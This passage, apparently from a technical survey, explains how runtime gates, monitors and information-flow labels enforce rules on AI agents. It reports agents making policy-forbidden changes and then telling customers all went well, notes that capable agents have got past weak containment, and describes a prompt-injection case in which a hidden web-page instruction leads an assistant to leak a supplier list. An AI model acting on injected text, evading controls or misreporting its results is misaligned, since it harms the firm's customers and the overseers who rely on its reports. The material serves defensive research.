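Ray's Theorem 1 describes exactly which rules such a gate can enforce. Its definitions of soundness and transparency are those of Ligatti and colleagues, adapted to actions that nobody can take back. A proposal stream is a complete account of what an agent would propose next after any history. A gate is sound if, for every proposal stream, the actions that take effect never break the rule. It is transparent if, for every stream whose proposals comply throughout, each action takes effect unchanged at the step where the agent proposes it. The theorem states that, for any rule $P$ that at least one trace satisfies, a deterministic gate that is both sound and transparent exists if and only if

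$$P \text{ is a safety property and } \mathrm{Good}(P) \in \mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$$

$\mathrm{Good}(P)$ is the set of finite traces that have not yet broken the rule beyond repair. $\mathrm{RA}[\mathcal{T};\Pi]$ is the class of such sets that an automaton like the one for rule A can recognize. $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of tests the automaton may make on amounts, names and counters, and $\Pi$ is a fixed list of yes-or-no facts supplied from outside. The theorem assumes that these facts are always correct. For rule C, which bans sending personal data to unapproved recipients, one of these facts is whether a text contains personal data, which a gate can only estimate.

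The second condition excludes safety properties that are too complicated for the automaton to track. Ray shows that if a gate may run any program, the condition requires only that a program can decide whether any given finite trace is still good.

One half of the proof constructs the gate. Given a safety property and an automaton that recognizes its good traces, the gate runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would move the automaton into a bad state. The gate is sound because the actions that take effect always form a good trace, and a safety property can be broken only by leaving the good traces. It is transparent because a compliant agent never proposes an action that leads to a bad state, so the gate never interferes with it. The table for Harlow and Oakes is an example of this construction.

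The other half shows that a gate can be sound and transparent only for safety properties. Suppose that a gate is sound and transparent for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace $x$ breaks the rule even though each of its opening stretches can be continued into a compliant trace. In Ray's example, $x$ is a payment followed by nothing forever. Let an agent propose the actions of $x$ one by one. At each step $t$, some compliant trace begins with the same $t$ actions. The gate decides only from the actions that have taken effect and the current proposal, so its decision is the same for both traces, and transparency requires it to allow the action. This holds at every step, so the gate allows all of $x$, which breaks the rule. This contradicts soundness, so the rule must be a safety property.

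This leaves the condition about automata. One can check whether a finite trace is good by feeding it to the gate and rejecting the trace as soon as the gate does anything other than allow an action. Transparency ensures that the gate allows every good trace, and soundness ensures that it stops every bad one. The gate is therefore itself an automaton of the required kind.

### Why the agent's randomness does not matter

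The word "every" in the definition of soundness is what makes the guarantee independent of the agent's behavior. In Ray's terms, temperature, rounding, reworded requests and model updates change only which stream occurs or how likely it is. Write $s$ for a stream and let $v(s)$ be 1 if the agent breaks the rule on that stream with the gate in place, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\Pr[\text{violation}] = \sum_s \Pr[s]\, v(s)$$

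For a sound gate, $v(s)$ is 0 for every stream, so the sum is 0 whatever the probabilities are. The firm does not need to know them, and they can change without affecting the result.

If an agent proposes a payment over the limit in one run out of a thousand, the gate refuses about ten such payments in ten thousand runs. If an update makes these proposals ten times as frequent, the gate refuses about a hundred. An attacker who hides instructions in an invoice can choose the worst possible stream of proposals, but the definition covers that stream too.

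Testing provides a different kind of assurance. Tests estimate the probabilities in the sum, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble later use. Establishing soundness requires a proof about only the gate, which is a short, deterministic program. The proof does not cover facts the gate receives from elsewhere, such as which bank accounts belong to the same supplier.

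Making the gate random would not let it enforce more rules either. Ray considers a gate that makes random choices but must be sound and transparent with probability one. The argument about the trace $x$ still works, because such a gate must allow the next action with probability one at every step.

### What soundness leaves out

A gate that blocks everything is sound for rule A, since a recipient who gets nothing can't get more than €500. Schneider describes the same extreme case, where a monitor enforces a policy by enforcing a stricter one that permits no execution at all. A claim that a gate has allowed no violations is therefore worth little without information about what else it blocked.

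Transparency rules out a gate that blocks everything, but it protects only agents that comply, so what happens after an attempted violation depends on the design. Schneider's monitor ends the run at the first attempt, and it can be both sound and transparent in the sense of Ligatti and colleagues. It would suit the email and payments assistant poorly, since one proposal to pay Harlow €400 would end the day's work. Ray's construction blocks only the offending action. It bases its decisions only on actions that took effect, so the refused €400 does not count against the €300 that follows.

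Neither requirement covers whether the agent finishes its task. An agent might propose nothing, pay the wrong supplier an amount within the limit, or keep proposing the same forbidden transfer until it runs out of attempts. The gate behaves correctly in all these cases. Getting the invoice paid is a liveness property, and the firm still has to rely on the model for it.

Blocking is a safe default only if doing nothing is compliant. Among the safety properties that a program can check, Ligatti and colleagues found exactly one that no sound monitor can enforce. Every trace violates that property, even the empty one. Nobody would write such a rule on purpose, but a duty to act can have a similar effect, because an agent that does nothing will eventually be in breach.

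### A deadline and a clock that nobody can stop

Rule D, the duty to answer refund requests within fourteen days, is a safety property because there is a definite moment of violation, when the fourteenth day ends and the request is still unanswered. A later reply can't restore compliance. Without the time limit, the rule would be a liveness property.

A gate that can only block doesn't help here, because it can refuse a bad reply but can't make the agent write a good one. Schneider noticed the problem with a similar rule, that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can't enforce that rule, because time keeps passing after it stops the program. If the rule counted program steps instead of seconds, a monitor could enforce it by halting the program, since a halted program takes no more steps, but the user would still be waiting.

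Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, built this into the theory by dividing events into two groups. A monitor can prevent a controllable event, such as a transfer. It can see an event that is only observable, such as a tick of the clock, but has to accept it. One of their examples, in which a delivery must follow each request within three time units, is rule D with a shorter deadline. Their argument that no monitor can enforce it takes three steps. With one tick a day, it runs like this for rule D:

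1. A monitor must accept a request followed by 14 ticks, because a reply could still arrive in time.
2. It must also accept the fifteenth tick, because it can't refuse ticks.
3. The trace now breaks the rule, and the monitor has accepted every event in it.

Basin and colleagues then strengthened the definition of safety to take account of this. Let $O$ be the set of events that are only observable. For every violating trace $\sigma$, finite or infinite, they require

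$$\exists i:\ \sigma_i \text{ does not end in an event from } O, \text{ and } \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

where the infinite traces are only those in which time keeps passing. Each violating trace must therefore contain a point beyond repair, and the event at that point must be one that the monitor could have prevented. A monitor that can observe and block can enforce a rule if and only if the rule meets this condition, the empty trace complies, and a program can decide whether a finite trace could still turn out compliant.

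Ray's theorem does not conflict with this. It assumes that the gate can refuse anything that appears in the trace, which is true of tool calls but not of clock ticks. For the three rules in question, the new condition gives these results:

| Rule | Event that completes a violation | Can the gate refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| A, daily limit | A transfer that takes the total above the limit | Yes |
| B, revocation | An email or transfer after the user revokes access | Yes |
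| D, deadline | The tick that ends the fourteenth day without an answer | No |

Rule B also involves an observable event, the user's revocation of access, which the gate should not prevent. The rule is still enforceable because revocation is not itself a violation. The violation would be an email sent afterward, which the gate can block. But notice of the revocation must reach the gate promptly. If it takes two seconds to arrive, the assistant can send an email in the meantime, and the gate will allow it because its records still show that the assistant has access.

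Which events a gate controls depends partly on how the system is built. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) gives the simplest case, a rule that some action never happens. A monitor can enforce this rule if it can suppress the action, but not if it can only observe it. A firm's gate can only observe a web search that runs on the model provider's servers. If the firm replaces it with a search tool that runs in its own code, the gate can block searches and so enforce a ban on certain queries.

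### A fallback that acts in time

A firm cannot control the passage of time, but it can give its enforcement program the power to act. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) distinguishes actions that an enforcer can suppress from actions that it can cause. An action is causable only if the system gives the enforcer an interface to carry it out. For example, deleting a customer's record is causable if the enforcer can itself send the deletion command to the database.

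Hublet, Lima and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, built an enforcer that uses this power. It can act before any tick of the clock, even when the system it supervises has done nothing. One of the rules they consider is that a firm must delete personal data within 30 days of a request. In the same notation, rule D is

$$\Box\,\forall r\,\big(\text{request}(r) \rightarrow \Diamond_{[0,14]}\ \text{answer}(r)\big)$$

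where $\Box$ means "at all times" and $\Diamond_{[0,14]}$ means "at some point in the next 14 days". A rule in this form is enforceable if the enforcer can see requests and cause answers.

*Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima et al., 2025) describes a successor to this program that keeps a queue of obligations and their deadlines. Suppose one refund request arrives on March 2 and another on March 3. The enforcer adds two entries, due on March 16 and March 17. The agent answers the first customer on March 5, and the enforcer removes that entry. The agent never answers the second, perhaps because the email looked like an advertisement. Just before the March 17 deadline expires, the enforcer sends an answer itself. Both customers get an answer whatever the agent does, though its behavior affects who sends the answer and how good it is. The enforcer can process between 1,000 and 10,000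 events a second, far more than a refunds department is likely to need.

Unlike an edit automaton, this enforcer does not have to indicate that an action has happened when it hasn't. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) explicitly combines the same two ideas. Its enforcer can insert an event before a clock tick if the system produces none, and it can never take back a released output. When actions are irreversible, an enforcer cannot wait to see how things turn out, but it can still act early.

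The guarantee comes with conditions on timing. The enforcer must see events in the order in which they occur, and it must be fast enough to act between two ticks. Hublet and colleagues write the second condition as

$$t > \delta_S + 2\delta_{S \leftrightarrow E} + \delta_E$$

Here $t$ is the time between ticks, $\delta_S$ the longest time the system needs to report events and carry out commands, $\delta_{S \leftrightarrow E}$ the longest time a message takes between system and enforcer, and $\delta_E$ the longest time the enforcer needs to decide. A deadline in days leaves plenty of time for these delays. A mail server outage on March 17 would be a more realistic problem, so a cautious firm would have the fallback act on day 12. This reduces transparency somewhat, because the fallback will then answer some customers whom the agent would have answered on day 13.

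Deciding what the fallback should send is harder. A fixed program can send a standard message, but if the rule requires a decision on the refund, an acknowledgment may not count as an answer. The program could decide by approving every overdue request below a certain amount, but this is expensive if the agent often misses deadlines. It could also pass the case to an employee on day 10. This makes compliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the enforcer can again observe the reply but not cause it.

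Rules are also harder to combine when a monitor can act as well as block. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on March 3, the user revokes the assistant's access on March 10, and nobody has replied by March 17. Rule D now requires a message. If rule B covers the fallback as well as the agent, it forbids that message, and no program can obey both rules. The tool from 2024 accepts only policies in which it can classify each kind of event as either caused or suppressed, so it would reject these two rules together if both referred to the same "send" event. The firm has to settle the conflict when it writes the rules, for instance by applying rule B only to messages the agent proposes and letting the fallback send its reply from a separate account.

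## Turning written rules into checks that cannot be skipped

A gate can guarantee compliance only if its check expresses the rule that its owner meant and every action the rule covers goes through the check before taking effect. Ray's theorem establishes neither condition, because it takes the rule as given and assumes that the gate receives every action. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, make the same assumptions for FORGE, a gate that evaluates rules written in Datalog, a database language. Their guarantee does not cover unsafe actions that the written policy permits.

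### An airline's cancellation rule in code

Much of the research on translating rules into checks uses τ-bench and its successor, τ²-bench. In these benchmarks, an agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy, and is scored by comparing the final database with the correct one. The airline's policy lets a customer cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or if the airline canceled the flight. Otherwise, economy and basic economy reservations can be canceled only if the customer has travel insurance "and the condition is met", while business flights "can always be canceled unconditionally". The agent must also get the customer's explicit confirmation before canceling.

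A programmer might turn this into the following check:

```
allow cancel(r) if
    confirmed(r)
    and ( now - r.booked_at <= 24 hours
          or r.canceled_by_airline
          or r.cabin == "business"
          or (r.insured and reason_is_covered(r)) )
```

Even for a plain fact like the booking time, the programmer has to decide where the check gets it. In one τ²-bench task, the customer gives a false booking time to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. With a gate from *Reason Less, Verify More* that read the time from the database, agents got this task right in all 16 runs, across several models and settings. Without the gate, they got it right at most once in 16.

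Checking for a covered reason is harder, because the only evidence of it is what the customer tells the agent. The programmer can make the check accept the customer's word, require a document or send the case to an employee, but the clause doesn't specify which. *NOMOS*, the system for compiling policies into gates, measures violations with hand-written reference rules that leave out the reason.

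"Unconditionally" is ambiguous too. The code above places the confirmation outside the brackets, so business customers must also confirm, but someone could read the clause as exempting them. The policy also restricts cancellations once the customer has flown part of the trip, and the programmer has to decide whether "unconditionally" overrides that restriction.

The word with the largest measured effect is "confirmation". Suppose a customer wants to cancel two reservations, the agent lists both, and the customer answers "yes" once. *NOMOS* counted violations in the same recorded airline conversations under two readings of the word. If each change needs its own confirmation, 66.3% of the agent's changes to the database broke the policy. If one "yes" covers everything the agent has just listed, 36.8% did.

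Even a faithful translation of a rule into a check can surprise people. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a task in which the correct solution upgrades a basic economy reservation and then changes its flights. The agent proposed the flight change first. Both orders lead to the same reservation, but the gate blocked the change because the policy forbids changing basic economy flights and the upgrade had not happened yet.

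### Compiling a whole policy document

A company's policy may contain hundreds of such clauses, so researchers have tried to automate the translation. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at IBM Research that produces checks called ToolGuards. It works in four steps, and the first three happen before the agent serves anyone.

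1. A language model reads the policy document and the tool descriptions, and lists the policy statements that apply to each tool. The cancellation clause yields three statements, all attached to the cancellation tool. The model sets aside any statement that no program could check before the call, with an explanation for a human reviewer.
2. The model writes examples of requests that comply with each statement and requests that violate it. Canceling an economy reservation 18 hours after booking complies. Canceling an uninsured one after 36 hours does not.
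3. A model turns the examples into software tests and writes guard code, revising it until it passes every test or runs out of attempts.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the guard inspects the arguments, the conversation and the relevant database records. If it finds a violation, it blocks the call and returns an explanation.

In the first step, the system using GPT-4o found only 77% of the passages it should have linked to a tool, and 88% of the passages it did link belonged there. Zwerdling and colleagues consider the missing passages the more serious problem, since an expert can easily strike out a wrong passage but has to notice a missing one. Adding irrelevant rules to the document made the results worse.

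Guard code from the best code-writing model passed an average of 82% of 61 handwritten tests when the model worked from a correct, hand-made list of statements, and 75% when it worked from the automatic list. The lowest rate for any one tool's guard was 54%. The guards failed more often on compliant requests than on violating ones, so they tended to block too much.

The agent itself still did considerably better with the guards. Success on repeated runs is usually reported as pass^k, the probability that $k$ runs of the same task all succeed. If a task succeeded in $c$ of $n$ runs, the estimate is

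$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over tasks. On the 22 airline tasks in which the customer asks for something the policy forbids, pass^1 rose from 0.450 to 0.685 and pass^10 from 0.227 to 0.500. Prompting the agent to reconsider each action against the policy raised pass^10 only to 0.273. These tasks favor a guard that blocks too much, however, because the right response often includes a refusal. The comparison left out the other 28 airline tasks, where wrongful blocks would do more damage. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which later used ToolGuards as a baseline on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, gave the system a list of statements that people had curated, so it did not test the fragile first step.

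Newer models write better rules. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, a model produced 16 airline rules in a single call, and they passed 32 of 33 hand-written tests. But *NOMOS* shows why the rules still need checking. When a mid-sized open model translated the policies, 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop could not work as written. The shop requires the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. This became a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two lookup tools the agent needs to identify anyone, so no conversation could have got past its opening. A leading commercial model made a similar mistake for the airline, writing an authentication rule that covered all 14 tools. The airline has no tool that authenticates anyone, so the rule would have refused every call.

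A program can find such defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools. A rule with the wrong meaning is harder to find. In *NOMOS*, one instruction required the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The translator turned this into a ban on sending requests for overdue bills, which are the only bills an agent should send them for. The error showed up when the system replayed old conversations through the rule, which would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs.

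Replaying old conversations does not reveal rules that the translator never wrote. In the shop, the compiled gate cut the share of violating changes from 30.8% to 6.9%. Of the 40 remaining violations, 21 fell under two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Omissions are common elsewhere too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a recall of 70.96% for model-generated rules in AgentSpec, another enforcement system, so nearly 30% of the necessary constraints were missing.

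*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that specification is the field's bottleneck. Its main figure comes from one benchmark, where only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language were correct in meaning. This probably overstates the difficulty of writing rules for gates, because a planning problem needs a formal description of an entire situation, while a gate's rule needs only a condition on one action.

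Some of the difficulty comes from how the original rules are written, and a firm can reduce it by writing better ones. Langflow, a product for building agents that now includes ToolGuards, advises its users to make each policy a single specific rule that a program can check from the call's arguments or from stored records. It warns against instructions such as "validate properly".

### Silent violations, and when a gate helps

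In the airline benchmark, the tools execute any well-formed call, even one that the policy forbids. The policy document warns that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules. *Reason Less, Verify More* found that in 78% of failed runs with gpt-4o-mini, a small model, the database ended up wrong although no tool had returned an error. The agent might then tell the customer that everything had gone well, and an operator reading the transcript would see no sign of a problem.

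Four hand-written gates raised the share of successful runs from 29.6% to 42.0% and the share of tasks that succeeded in all five runs from 8% to 26%. Of the 31 additional successful runs, 25 came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked something at least once. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be chance. A replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs found almost the same overall gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

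The gates differed greatly in quality. An audit checked each blocked call and counted the block as wrong if the benchmark's own solution to the task contained that call.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation must be eligible | 161 | 161 | 0 |
| Agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | 20 |
| Baggage charges must follow the allowance | 42 | 2 | 40 |
| Passenger count must stay the same | 9 | 9 | 0 |

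The baggage gate was wrong 95% of the time, even though it is as deterministic as the cancellation gate. When gates were removed one at a time from a slightly larger set, only the loss of the cancellation gate lowered the success rate. Removing any other gate raised it, including the passenger gate, which never blocked a correct call. A correct block does not help the customer if the agent then fails to find a permitted solution. On one task, the agent kept hitting the same refusal and failed all five runs.

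Gates raised success where the tools allowed violations, the agents attempted them, and a program could use stored records to check whether a call broke the rule. In the shop benchmark, many tools already reject forbidden calls with an error. Success there was 62.5% without added gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the drop came from a programming error that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

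The evidence that this carries over to stronger models is weaker. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the paper reports only five runs per task and no replication. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.2 and may attempt fewer forbidden changes, which would leave fewer for the gates to block. The gates were also written and tested on the same tasks, so success on unfamiliar tasks could be lower.

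### Whether a rule can ever fire

Some mistakes make a rule do nothing. Suppose a programmer writes the two-state automaton for rule B, the ban on sending after revocation, but forgets the transition from "active" to "revoked". The gate runs without errors and never blocks anything. Ray proves that if the rule language is expressive enough, no program can determine, for every set of rules, whether those rules can ever block an action.

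The proof relies on counter machines, which are minimal computers with two counters. Their instructions can add one to a counter, subtract one from it, or test whether it is zero. These machines can nevertheless carry out any computation, and it is a classical result that no program can decide, for every counter machine, whether it will ever halt. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. Take any counter machine and write a rule set with two counters that imitates it. Each time the agent acts, the rule set carries out the machine's next instruction.
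2. Define the rule set so that a violation occurs when the machine halts. The rule set can then fire if and only if the machine halts.
3. A program that could tell whether any rule set can fire could therefore tell whether any counter machine halts, which is impossible.

Ray also describes a restricted rule language for which a program can always determine whether the rules can fire, using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. In this language, counters may only go up. Each test compares one counter, or one counter plus the proposed amount, with a fixed number. A rule that keeps separate counters for each recipient may use only the counters of the recipient named in the action.

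Rule A, the daily limit of €500 per recipient, shows why the restrictions help. In whole euros, the counter needs only 502 values, 0 to 500 and "more than 500", because increases beyond the limit make no difference. Recipients also do not affect one another, so if the rule can fire at all, it can fire with a single recipient. The program therefore has a finite number of cases to search, even though the firm may pay any number of suppliers. The restricted language also covers rule B, quotas, and requirements to authenticate before getting access.

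It excludes some ordinary business rules. If refunds from a supplier reduced the day's total, the counter would have to go down as well as up. Comparing separate totals for payments and refunds would not help, because the difference between two rising totals can rise and fall. Ray therefore bans comparisons between counters too. A single net total doesn't make the question unanswerable, since the impossibility proof needs two counters that can go both up and down, but Ray's method does not cover it.

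All of this concerns analyzing rules in advance. A gate can still decide each action as it arrives, and some rule languages guarantee a decision. Palumbo and colleagues chose Datalog partly because its rules, applied to a finite list of facts, always produce an answer. Checking that a rule can fire is also only a minimal test, and the inverted rule on overdue bills would have passed it. Faults can also arise from combinations of rules. *NOMOS* checks rules one at a time, so it accepts a pair in which each rule blocks the tool the agent needs to satisfy the other.

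### Anderson's three requirements

Even a correct rule is no use if actions can go around the check. Computer security researchers studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported on behalf of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel was mainly worried about a malicious user who could write and run programs on it. It recommended a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

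- It must be tamper-proof, since anyone who can alter it can switch off the protection.
- It must always be invoked. If some program is exempt from the check, that program becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the other two requirements itself.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works in every case.

Anderson had little faith in hiring experts to attack a finished system, because if they fail to break in, its security is still unknown. Anderson's report applied the requirements to a Honeywell computer then in use. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check did not apply when the operating system acted on the program's behalf. One could count the operating system as part of the monitor, but it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

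As with the panel's malicious user, nobody can predict what an agent will request, and an attacker may be influencing it. But the gate that checks its requests can be small. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote policies for an airline, a shop and a telephone company as 45 rules in 583 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved that their gate allows a call only if the formal policy permits it. In tests with five small models, unguarded agents made at least 33 changes that the policy forbids, while guarded agents made none. The proof does not cover the ordinary code that gives the gate facts about customers and orders, or whether the 45 rules match what the companies intended.

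### Keeping credentials away from the model

The requirement that the check always be invoked is called complete mediation. For the email and payments assistant, it means that money can leave the account only through the gate. The firm can achieve this by giving the bank's access key only to the gate's own process, so that the bank rejects requests from anywhere else. If the key is in a file the agent can read, or in the text the model receives, any tool that can reach the internet is a possible second route to the bank. Restricting the key to the gate means the firm does not have to foresee every route the agent might try. Replit's separation of the development database from the live one has the same advantage.

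To make the gate tamper-proof, the firm must prevent the agent from writing to anything the gate relies on, including its rules, counters and records of human approvals. Sankar and colleagues store approvals where the model cannot create them, so a note in a document claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect on the gate. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from their guarantee any policy that lets the agent change it. Programming agents need particular care because they edit files, and the gate's settings may be in one. Capable agents have already got past weak containment, so a firm should not count on an agent overlooking a gap.

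### Tools that can do almost anything

A payment tool does one thing, which its arguments specify. A shell is harder to check because it runs any command on a computer, and the text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do. For example, a rule against deleting a certain file could search each command for the usual delete instruction, but a short program or many ordinary utilities could also delete the file.

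The gate built by Sankar and colleagues blocks any call whose effect it cannot model, including general shell commands. Calls to such tools made up 13% of those it blocked in simulated attacks. Blocking these calls is safe, but a programming agent without a shell would be of limited use.

Another approach is to put the check at a point that all the routes share. Every program that deletes a file must ask the operating system to do it, so a check there applies whatever command the agent typed. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules at this level and compares the approach with matching patterns in tool calls, the method behind Claude Code's hooks. However, the operating system has less information about the purpose of a request. A check there can detect that a program is writing to a customer file, but not whether the change is the refund that an employee approved. A firm may therefore need checks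 at the tool for business rules and in the operating system for rules about files and network connections.

Anderson's panel thought that a secure database query system was feasible on existing machines if users could only submit queries and could not do general programming. By the same logic, an assistant with three narrow tools is much easier to control than one with a shell. But narrow tools can overlap. If the assistant can pay Harlow Print by bank transfer or by company card, both tools must add to the same counter, or Harlow could receive €500 by each route.

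An agent can also break a rule without calling a tool. Rule C, on personal data, applies to the assistant's closing message as well as to an email. The gate that Sankar and colleagues tested checks only tool calls, so attacks whose harm lies in the agent's reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones. To enforce rule C, the firm has to treat every reply as an action and send it through the gate.

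### When the facts change after the check

A gate can check every action and still let a violation through if the facts change after the check but before the action takes effect. Suppose Harlow has received nothing today, and two runs of the assistant each propose to pay it €300 at almost the same time. If the gate adds a payment to the counter only after the bank confirms it, both proposals pass. The gate can prevent this by checking the payment and setting the money aside in one indivisible step.

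| Event | Counter updated after the bank confirms | Counter updated with the check |
|---|---|---|
| First run proposes €300 | 300 ≤ 500, allow; counter stays at 0 | 300 ≤ 500, allow; counter becomes 300 |
| Second run proposes €300 | 300 ≤ 500, allow; counter stays at 0 | 600 > 500, block |
| Bank completes the payments | Harlow has received €600 | Harlow has received €300 |

The gate in *LEANGUARD* works in the second way. It records each allowed call before the tool runs, and later adds whether the call succeeded, failed or had an unknown result. If the connection to the bank breaks and nobody knows whether the payment went through, the €300 stays in the running total. This may block a legitimate payment later in the day, but it cannot lead to a total above the limit.

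Approvals can go out of date in the same way. A manager might approve a payment to Harlow minutes before someone changes the account number in the supplier list. Sankar and colleagues tie each single-use confirmation to the exact action, its arguments and a fingerprint of the records the decision depended on. If any of these change, the confirmation no longer counts and the agent has to ask again.

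None of this helps with changes the gate cannot detect. If an employee pays Harlow €400 through the bank's website, the gate's counter does not change, and the assistant can still pay another €500. If the firm meant the limit to apply only to the assistant, this does not break rule A. If the limit applies to the whole firm, the gate needs the bank's own record of payments, or the bank has to enforce the limit.

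### Trust in the rule writer

One objection is that these checks only move trust from the model to whoever writes the rules. *NOMOS* raises it against hand-written gates, arguing that the bottleneck shifts to the policy engineer. The translation failures and the baggage gate support this objection. Wang and colleagues add that ordinary users cannot write formal rules, so products tend to accept policies in plain language.

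But a rule in a prompt also depends on the person who wrote it. Of the 21 commercial and open-source agent systems that Wang and colleagues surveyed, 14 let users specify policies, often in a text file that the model is supposed to follow. The effect of such a file also depends on how the model interprets it, which can change from one run to the next, so one "yes" might cover two cancellations on one run but not on another. To turn the rule into code, the airline has to choose a single interpretation, which a lawyer or manager can see and object to.

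A fixed check is also much easier to examine, because one test shows how it will handle a case until someone changes the code. The audit that exposed the baggage gate and the replay that exposed the inverted rule on overdue bills both relied on this. After a correction, the firm can rerun the old cases to confirm that the error is gone, whereas tests of a model can only estimate how often it errs.

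A fixed check also repeats its mistakes. Suppose the check is based on a misread clause that affects 200 of 10,000 refund requests. It will get all 200 wrong, whereas a model that reads the clause each time might get 190 right. If the mistake makes the check too lenient and the rule is also in the prompt, a violation still occurs only if the model proposes it, so the firm is usually no worse off than without the check. If the mistake makes the check too strict, it turns away all 200 customers, including those the model would have served correctly.

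Rules that are too strict are at least easy to notice, because the gate logs every refusal and customers complain. A missing rule leaves no such trace, and neither tests of the existing rules nor a proof about the gate will reveal it, so someone has to go back to the original document. Zwerdling and colleagues built a review screen for this. It highlights the sentences linked to each tool so that an expert can look for ones that no rule covers.

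## Rules about where instructions and data come from

Some rules depend on who asked for an action, which can't be determined from the action alone. Suppose a manager asks the email and payments assistant to check the opening hours on Harlow Print's website and then email the firm's supplier list to Ward Audit. The assistant opens the page and sends the email. In a second case, the manager asks only for the opening hours, but a stranger has hidden an instruction on the page to email the supplier list to the same address, and the assistant follows it. Both traces contain the same page visit and the same email, word for word, although the manager authorized the email only in the first case.

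A gate that decides only from the proposed action and the trace so far must treat the two emails alike, so it either allows the attack or refuses the manager's own request. Under the assumptions of Ray's theorem, a gate can do better by also consulting facts supplied from outside, but it then needs a source for the fact that the request came from the manager.

Security researchers call this attack prompt injection. It works because the model receives the manager's message and the web page as one stream of tokens. Willison (2025) writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model obey one part of its input and treat another part only as data.

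### Non-interference

One precise version of the rule is that untrusted text must make no difference to what the agent does, a requirement known as non-interference. Write $t$ for the trusted input (the manager's message), $u$ and $u'$ for two versions of the untrusted input (the page with and without hidden text), and $a$ for a sequence of emails and payments. An agent that samples its output satisfies non-interference if, for all $t$, $u$, $u'$ and $a$,

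$$\Pr[a \mid t, u] = \Pr[a \mid t, u']$$

The agent's behavior may vary between runs, but the page may not change how likely each behavior is. Suppose the manager asks only for the opening hours. If the assistant emails the supplier list in 300 of 1,000 runs when the page contains the hidden text, and in none when it doesn't, the page interferes. The reply to the manager is not part of $a$, because it has to depend on the page.

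A single trace cannot refute non-interference. Suppose the assistant sent the list although the manager had asked only about opening hours. A badly built assistant might do that whatever the page contained, and it would still satisfy the definition. Showing that the page mattered requires a comparison with runs on a different page. Clarkson and Schneider named requirements of this kind hyperproperties. If $T$ is the set of all traces a system can produce, an ordinary property $P$ requires $T \subseteq P$, so one trace outside $P$ is enough to show a violation. A hyperproperty $H$ is a set of sets of traces and requires $T \in H$.

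If a deterministic system behaves differently in two runs with the same trusted input but different emails, that is enough to refute non-interference. An agent that samples might behave differently by chance, so a tester needs many runs with each email. A gate has only the current run. It could have the agent repeat that run without the untrusted content, but one comparison would not rule out chance.

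### Labels in place of comparisons

Labels turn the requirement into one that a gate can check in a single run. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches labels to all the data an agent handles. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label can list the people allowed to read the data. If the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, only people on both lists may read it:

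$$R_z = R_x \cap R_y$$

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use two rules that they consider sufficient for most practical cases. The trusted-action rule permits a call only if the model selected it in a context free of untrusted data. The permitted-flow rule lets data leave only if every recipient is on the data's reader list.

Each violation of either rule occurs at a single proposed call, so both rules are safety properties and a gate can enforce them. But the trusted-action rule is stricter than non-interference, because it forbids acting after exposure to untrusted text even if the text had no effect. In both Ward Audit episodes, the assistant opened the page before proposing the email, so the gate blocks both the attack and the manager's request. The manager's request would have succeeded if the assistant had sent the email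 before opening the page.

Labels guarantee non-interference only if they follow every route by which data can influence an action. Even then, the checks can leak a little, because whether a check stops a run may depend on the data it protects. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, define a small programming language for agents and prove, in Lean, a form of non-interference that allows for this. Let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the probabilities of what an observer sees under two inputs that should look the same to that observer. Then

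$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)| \;\leq\; \frac{\mathrm{div}(\mu) + \mathrm{div}(\nu)}{2}$$

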